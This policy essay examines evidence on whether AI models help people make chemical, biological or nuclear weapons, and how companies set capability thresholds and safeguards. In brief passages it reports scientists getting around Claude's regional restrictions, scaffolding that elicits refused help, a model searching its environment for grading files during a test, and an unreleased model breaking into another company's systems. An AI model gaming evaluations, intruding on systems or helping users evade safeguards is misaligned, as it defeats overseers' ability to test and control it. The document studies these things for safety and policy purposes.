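The multiplication described for the production chain also applies to these participants' results. Day two was the bottleneck, and everyone who got past it also finished day three. The group with AI did better, but if AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

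A second attempt narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that four people with AI and three without it had finished after that attempt, although their description of the second attempts implies that only two without it had. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so neither group's results show what novices could do alone. The trial was a pilot, meant mainly to find out how to run such studies.

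Its most useful findings may be the small ones. While preparing the trial, the team used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, which repeatedly directed volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Most people found the video and sound distracting and went back to text. The o1 model didn't make the red-button mistake, but its long answers slowed readers down. Newer models presumably do better on both counts, though a model can still only give good directions for equipment it can identify.

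Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future trials let people attempt every part of a procedure, even after failing an earlier part. This would provide enough attempts at each part to estimate its success rate separately. In their own trial, only one person without AI reached day three on the first attempt.

#### The gap between plans and performance

Scale AI's computer-based study and the trial with 153 novices both used models from about the same period and compared AI with the internet alone. AI made novices about four times as accurate on the computer-based tasks but didn't measurably help them finish the work in a laboratory. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks were different, but it supports the sceptics' claim that there is a large gap between having advice and being able to do the work, at least for complete beginners using the models of 2025.

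The reason for that gap is harder to identify. The novices may have lacked manual skill, failed to notice things that a model would have needed to know, or run out of time. If lack of time was the main problem, a real attacker with months to practise might have done better than the volunteers.

#### From biology to chemistry

None of the laboratory trials that Gupta and colleagues list is in chemistry, and safety is probably one reason. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that a task for novices must be harmless even if they get it wrong, and so must anything that might form by mistake. That is difficult to guarantee with chemicals. A trial with a safe substitute would leave out the danger, so it could make the work look easier than it is.

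In other ways, AI may help more in chemistry than the biological trials suggest. Chemists don't have to keep anything alive, and Danzig, who studied Aum Shinrikyo, thought that trained people could make chemical weapons by following a recipe. If following written instructions works more reliably in chemistry than in biology, better instructions should help chemists more.

Making a small amount of a harmless chemical would also be weak evidence that the same person could make a large amount of a dangerous one. So the biological trials are the best available evidence on whether advice improves what people can do in practice, but they can't show whether AI would help a chemist more or less than it helps a biologist.

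### What specialists concluded

Because there have been so few trials, surveys provide some of the evidence. Bajema and Zarka's survey, published in September 2025, had about 150 questions, and respondents answered only the parts they knew about. Most chemical questions got 17 to 34 answers, and most biological questions got 29 to 53. The nuclear questions got somewhat more answers than the chemical ones. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

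Bajema and Zarka conclude from the survey that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it could speed up many parts of the work but would help beginners much less than people with skill and resources. On chemical weapons, respondents agreed that AI can help predict the properties of new chemicals. They thought the claim that AI could automate most stages of production was overstated, and said that making and weaponising chemical agents still takes advanced skill, proper facilities and safety measures.

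That agrees fairly well with the laboratory trials so far. But with only 17 answers to a question, nine people make a majority, and many of the respondents probably know one another's work and so share assumptions. They were also looking five to ten years ahead without having seen the models of 2026.

"Accelerator" is also less comforting than it sounds, because a faster project has a better chance of staying hidden.

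### Novices or trained people

Whether AI helps novices or experts more depends partly on whether the gain is measured relative to their starting chance or in percentage points. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing a project from 0.01% to 0.04%, and a trained chemist's from 2% to 3%. The novice's chance quadruples and the chemist's rises by half, but the chemist's gain in percentage points is about 33 times as large. AI's help to novices would add more to the total risk than its help to chemists only if more than about 33 novices tried for every chemist.

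Existing trials can't supply the real numbers, because few of them compare the two groups. Both laboratory trials described above recruited only novices. DualChem tested chemistry graduates, and the announcement gives no result for beginners. Gupta and colleagues deliberately left out people with more training, reasoning that such people could already plan an attack and that AI companies mainly want to know whether a model makes new people dangerous. That choice is sensible for that question, but it excludes the people whom the Vienna respondents expected to gain the most.

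*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, finds mixed evidence on whether AI helps people with laboratory tasks and suggests that any benefit may depend on what they already know. It notes that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to work in a subject they never studied.

#### The scientists Anthropic blocked

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence about who seeks this kind of help. It describes cases in which the company stopped misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that five of the cases involved biological research with possible uses in weapons. The users were working scientists who had got around Claude's regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their research.

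Over 30 days, Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts that might be cause for concern. It couldn't tell whether any of the scientists meant harm. Volz explains in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the research that leads to vaccines can also help make a pathogen more dangerous.

These cases suggest that trained people find the models useful enough to go to some trouble to get access. They don't show how much the models helped, because nobody compared the scientists with colleagues who had no AI. Some of the scientists may have wanted only faster paperwork. In one case, for example, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application.

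The cases also don't show that experts seek dangerous help more often than novices. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, which are unlikely to include a beginner's clumsy question. Advanced work is also easier to spot when searching for dangerous biology. The report covers seven kinds of misuse, including biological misuse and conventional weapons but not chemical or nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show how many chemists have asked for similar help.

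The same report says of computer crime that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic describes individuals who ran hacking campaigns that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier, so AI does seem to have made up for missing expertise in that field. However, a hacker's whole project takes place on computers, where a model can carry out the steps itself, as it could in Scale AI's study.

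Anthropic says it is concerned about states as well as beginners. To explain why it restricts biology questions, the company cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and says its strongest models could speed these up. No published trial has tested this claim, and such a trial would be hard to run outside a government.

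### Newer models and bigger trials

The biological cases in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more capable Fable and Mythos models. The laboratory trials are older, and models have improved greatly since the middle of 2025, particularly at long tasks they carry out on their own. The lack of a measurable benefit then is only weak evidence about what a novice could do with help now.

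Most of the tests described here used a plain chat model or a list of questions, so they may also understate what current models can do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that software that lets a model plan, use other programs and act on the results can make it more capable than the model alone. Such software can also provide help that the model would otherwise refuse to give.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues warn could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed. During one of Reflection's biology tests, Beam searched its computer environment for files that might reveal how its work would be graded. It found none, but a model that searches for such files may not behave the same way when it isn't being graded.

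New laboratory trials would help, and Reflection is in the early stages of running some for its more capable models. Smaller effects take more participants to detect. If 6.6% of novices finish without AI, as in the 2025 trial, researchers would need about 640 people, four times as many as took part in that trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. If newer models have raised the completion rate to 30%, fewer than 100 people would be enough to detect the increase.

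## How AI companies and governments have acted on the argument

AI companies release models much faster than anyone can run laboratory trials, so they have had to decide with little evidence how much protection to add. The largest companies do this with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add protections. The protections come early if a model can cross a threshold by helping with one stage of production, but they may come much later or never if it has to help with the whole chain.

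### What the thresholds require

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for nuclear weapons. The threshold for known weapons applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. This wording covers every step through delivery, and "obtain" includes attackers who get a weapon without making it.

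A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon if it would let a well-resourced team get all the way from design to deployment when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. Such a team might have millions of dollars and members who recently earned doctorates at leading universities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model is "High" if it gives novices, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The definition doesn't mention delivery, the last stage, so a model could be High without helping with it. A model is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could use connected equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. OpenAI promises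 to put safeguards on a High model before releasing it, and to stop developing a Critical one until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes a search for scenarios in which the model could help attackers enough to add expected harm "at a severe scale". By this measure, the number of stages doesn't matter in itself. If a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 2% in an attack that would kill 1,000 people, it adds ten expected deaths per attempt, whichever stage it helped with. This approach reflects how the chances of success at each stage combine better than a list of stages does, but it needs numbers that nobody has. Google DeepMind calls its own estimates "highly uncertain" and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention.

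A model meets Amazon's threshold, published in 2025, if it can teach a non-expert well enough to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The trial by Gupta and colleagues grew out of this definition, so their experts graded both the model's instruction and the finished plans. Requiring reliability sets a high bar, because a model could raise a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold increase, without making success reliable.

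| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much of the chain | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Not covered |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Design to deployment | Not covered |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with some relevant background | Creating a known threat | Under research |
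| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Developing a new threat, or making one automatically | Under research |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | Any help that adds enough expected harm | Covered |
| Amazon | Non-experts | Production and deployment | Covered |

The thresholds also depend on what a company compares its model with. OpenAI compares the help its models give with that of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. This fixed baseline keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. Suppose each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 20% compared with the one before. No single model would look alarming next to its predecessor, but the tenth would give a novice about six times the original chance.

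None of these companies has published a numerical cutoff for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will decide this, and instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety. The independent commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes improvements that Google DeepMind made in April 2026 but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. That criticism applies to much of the industry. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires an outside review of its risk reports only in limited circumstances, which don't include crossing a chemical or biological threshold.

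### How much harm counts

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway probably falls short of this, since most of the thousands of people it injured were not gravely hurt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with newer laws, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The subway attack killed too few people to meet that threshold either.

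Anthropic's threshold for new weapons applies only to those whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, according to a footnote. The threshold explicitly includes chemical weapons, but it is hard to see how one could have consequences on that scale, because its harm doesn't spread from person to person.

So a model could stay below some of these thresholds and still make an attack like Aum's more likely. This gap is probably smaller in practice than it looks, because a safeguard that stops a model from helping with nerve agents applies whether the user hopes to kill a few people or many.

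### Testing biology first

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI treats the model as High for biology and chemistry together, but the tests behind that decision are all biological. OpenAI explains this focus on biology as it did in its 2025 framework, saying that biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones. Anthropic gives a similar reason for having concentrated on biology at first.

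OpenAI suspects that one of the main bottlenecks for novices is learning laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It therefore gave Astra four tests of those abilities. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also calculated its score with every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Expert benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
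| Troubleshooting virology, with some images | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Correcting errors in published procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Obscure know-how, multiple choice | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

For three of the tests, the benchmark is a score that only about one in five experts beat. For the multiple-choice test, it is the score from choosing the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra clearly passed two of the four benchmarks and passed a third only on the generous count. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High, and added that laboratory trials might change its mind.

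This reasoning uses the sceptics' argument as a reason for concern. The threshold covers everything a novice must do to create a threat, but each test measures only a small part of that work. OpenAI connects the two by testing the part it thinks holds novices back. If the bottleneck is somewhere else, such as getting materials or working without injury, a high score is much weaker evidence that a novice could succeed.

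The tests also use the term "tacit knowledge" loosely. They are meant to cover things that people learn only by doing the work or by asking someone who has done it. But every question has an answer that an expert could write down, so the tests measure what Collins would have called concealed or mismatched knowledge and can't measure skill that nobody can put into words.

#### Can biology stand in for chemistry?

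If a model could help a novice with chemical weapons before it could help with biological ones, tests of its biological capabilities would reveal the danger too late. That could happen if written instructions work more reliably in chemistry than in biology, as Danzig's remarks suggest.

This problem is mostly resolved for Astra, because a High rating on biological grounds also triggers protections for chemistry. It could return at the Critical level. OpenAI ran four current tests for that level, which ask the model to predict, for example, how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra stayed below the threshold, but a model that does poorly on these tests could still be very good at designing toxic chemicals.

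Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, have covered chemistry slightly more over time. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, the company said it ran no chemical evaluations of its own because it was prioritizing biology. It did have some protections against chemical misuse. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in 2026, Anthropic asked experts, apparently only three, to judge the model's help with chemical weapons too. It concluded that the model had reached the company's threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons.

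Three people can spot an obvious danger, but they can give only a rough estimate of how much a model raises the odds, and if they disagree, one person's opinion decides the majority. Written tests for chemistry, such as DualChem, are now better, but the companies' published decisions are still based mainly on biology.

### Nuclear weapons and the role of governments

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked nuclear and radiological risks alongside chemical and biological ones. In the December 2024 system card for its o1 model, OpenAI concluded that the model couldn't give meaningful help with a nuclear weapon, but cautioned that its testing was limited because it used only unclassified information.

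In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its main "Tracked Categories" to a new group of "Research Categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. It justified the move partly with the argument from many stages, saying that a working weapon requires a lot of expertise and classified information, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. It also said that nobody can fully study the subject without access to government secrets.

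Of these reasons, physical barriers justify worrying less about misuse, but secrecy only makes the risk harder to assess. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to reverse before the company tracks it. OpenAI doesn't say which condition nuclear risk fails, but its explanation points at least partly to measurement, so the move is only weak evidence that models can't help.

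OpenAI still builds protections against requests for help with nuclear weapons and tests whether its models refuse them. The danger it describes includes a model that speeds up "access to a nuclear threat while remaining undetected", so help with secrecy would count as well as help with bomb design.

Anthropic has narrowed its thresholds too. Those it adopted in October 2024 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together (Anthropic, 2024). In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop such weapons, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). The current table of thresholds has no equivalent for nuclear programmes. It lists weapons development as a field in which automated research could threaten international security, but Anthropic's tests for that threshold cover only research on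 AI.

#### Testing behind closed doors

Anthropic leaves testing its models for nuclear risks to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. They have worked together since 2024. According to the Claude Opus 4 system card, the agency tests the models and gives Anthropic only general results and advice, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

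The arrangement lets government specialists check a model's answers about weapon design, which a company's staff may be unable to do because the correct answers are secret. The specialists can't explain the details to the company, and outsiders have no way to check the results. If the agency found that a model could greatly help a state design its weapons, the public might see only stronger protections.

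In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had developed software to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from ordinary ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. It was right 96% of the time in early tests. But when worrying conversations are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones even if the software seldom makes mistakes. If one conversation in 100,000 were worrying and the software wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one, so people would need to review the conversations it flagged.

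#### What the law asks for

Because of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies publish how they assess and reduce the largest risks. OpenAI's document covers all four kinds of weapon and sorts models into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier offers little that a search engine doesn't, or gives minor help to experts. The middle tier is the same as the High threshold. OpenAI's example of the top tier is a model that carries out the whole process by itself, from design and acquisition to production and deployment.

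The higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, though, and OpenAI again explains why it can't fully assess nuclear ones. Publication lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, but the nuclear tests are still missing.

The thresholds may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August that its framework no longer suited the systems it was building. It reached this decision because Astra had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks and an unreleased model had broken into another company's systems during a test.

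### An early attempt to judge each stage

Before most of these thresholds existed, Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies proposed a way to examine AI's help with production piece by piece, in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (2024). Stewart starts by asking whether an output that might be relevant to a weapon adds something new or repackages what is already online, and in particular whether the model can pass on tacit knowledge. These first questions also include whether laws such as export controls already forbid the output, whether blocking it would be proportionate, and whether blocking it is practical when anyone can download some models.

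Stewart then describes five ways in which a model might help:

1. It could break a production process into steps and list what each requires.
2. It could give technical assistance by diagnosing problems that the user describes or shows it.
3. It could write software to simulate a process or evaluate a design.
4. It could design parts.
5. It could send those designs to a manufacturing service.

He was least worried about models giving an outline. Books and websites probably contain the same information, so he thought it would usually be disproportionate to stop them. He expected simulation to be one of the main areas where models could help. Models couldn't produce working engineering designs at the time, and he wanted companies to prevent them from designing weapon parts before they became capable of it.

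Later evidence partly supports his view of outlines. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, AI helped materially with radiological plans but not with chemical ones, so the value of such help seems to depend on the weapon.

Stewart also lists limits of the models that protected against misuse without any effort by the companies. Models made things up, lacked specialist knowledge, and had not been trained for simulation or engineering design. He warned that these limits "may well disappear over time (even rapidly)". In the two and a half years since, several have weakened considerably as models have learned to write long programs, use other software and answer specialists' troubleshooting questions.

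Companies kept much of his approach. He asked what a model adds, and OpenAI measures this against the tools available in 2021. Its laboratory tests focus on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. Its Critical level covers models connected to equipment, a risk similar to the one he saw in manufacturing services. He also suggested fewer restrictions for some vetted users, and Anthropic now allows exemptions for trusted users.

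AI companies and governments have mostly not followed the advice to examine each weapon separately. The published tests cover little engineering design or simulation, which matter more for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. Tests built around biology can miss those abilities completely, even if they cover every stage of a biological attack.

### Where to put the protection

People who agree about the steps needed to make chemical and nuclear weapons still disagree about where to put safeguards. Some would concentrate on the bottleneck, especially by guarding materials and paying for inspections, as nuclear policy largely does already.

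Halving the chance of success at any stage has the same effect on the whole chain, so the arithmetic alone is no reason to focus on the bottleneck. The better reason for guarding materials is that it works against everyone, including people who use no AI or a model without safeguards, and it still works when a better model comes out.

The approach assumes that every attacker has to go through the guarded stage. That is nearly true for nuclear weapons but not for chemical ones, because an attacker who misuses an existing industrial substance may avoid some controls. A government that protected only one kind of material would push some attackers towards another. The approach also assumes that governments will keep up the effort, and the recent American funding cuts show that they may not.

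#### Safeguards in the models

Others want AI companies to refuse dangerous help and watch for misuse, because the physical barriers may not last. OpenAI accepts in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that people still need laboratories and materials, but adds that "those barriers are not absolute". Companies have largely adopted this position without waiting for proof. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that several recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had done so for the same reason with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

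These companies restrict their models when they can no longer show that AI doesn't help people complete all the steps, whereas sceptics want evidence that it does. If the sceptics are right, the main harm from the restrictions is that honest chemists and biologists get fewer answers. Stewart warned about this, and pointed out that the restrictions can also hinder people who study how to stop the spread of weapons.

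Model safeguards can withhold AI's help at every stage of making a weapon, while guards at a warehouse protect only one stage. But safeguards protect only against people who depend on a model that has them. Suppose an unprotected model would raise an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and safeguards deny that help to nine attackers in ten. The average chance is then 0.12%, so the safeguards have removed 90% of the increase. If half the attackers switch to an equally capable model with no safeguards, the average rises to 0.21%, and the safeguards remove only 45% of the increase.

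OpenAI and Anthropic both take other developers into account in their safety policies. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its protections if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on all developers, and it separates what it promises from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of its promises still don't depend on competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research organisation GovAI, notes that these include its current protections against chemical and biological misuse.

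A safeguard can look complete in a company's policy and still miss a large amount of actual use. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its software for blocking help with biological weapons had not covered some work by contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious item in the company's risk report. Those chats were not necessarily dangerous, and contractors are a much smaller group than the public.

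#### Attention to simpler attacks

Critics such as Ryan Brobst, Arnold and Mauroni think that the focus on mass-casualty weapons draws attention away from attacks that people already carry out. The argument about many steps supports their view, because simple attacks take fewer steps, so more people can complete them and more people try.

The same argument implies that AI adds less to each simple attack, because these attacks already have a high chance of success and little room to improve. Simple attacks can still account for more of the added harm because there are so many of them. Suppose AI raises the success rate of 100 conventional attacks a year from 50% to 55%, and each success kills five people. That adds 25 expected deaths a year. If AI also raises the chance of success of one chemical attempt a year from 1% to 3%, and success would kill 500 people, that adds 10 expected deaths.

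The numbers in this example are invented. Different ones would reverse the order, and nobody has the real ones. But the example shows that thresholds covering only very large attacks depend on an assumption that the size of the worst case matters more than the number of attempts. This assumption is easiest to defend for a contagious disease or a nuclear explosion, and harder to defend for chemical weapons, which have usually killed fewer people than their makers hoped.

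Companies have rules against helping with ordinary violence. OpenAI reports that Astra handles requests for help with planning violent attacks more safely than its predecessor. But these requests don't count towards the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, so a rise in them wouldn't by itself require the company to delay a model under those thresholds.
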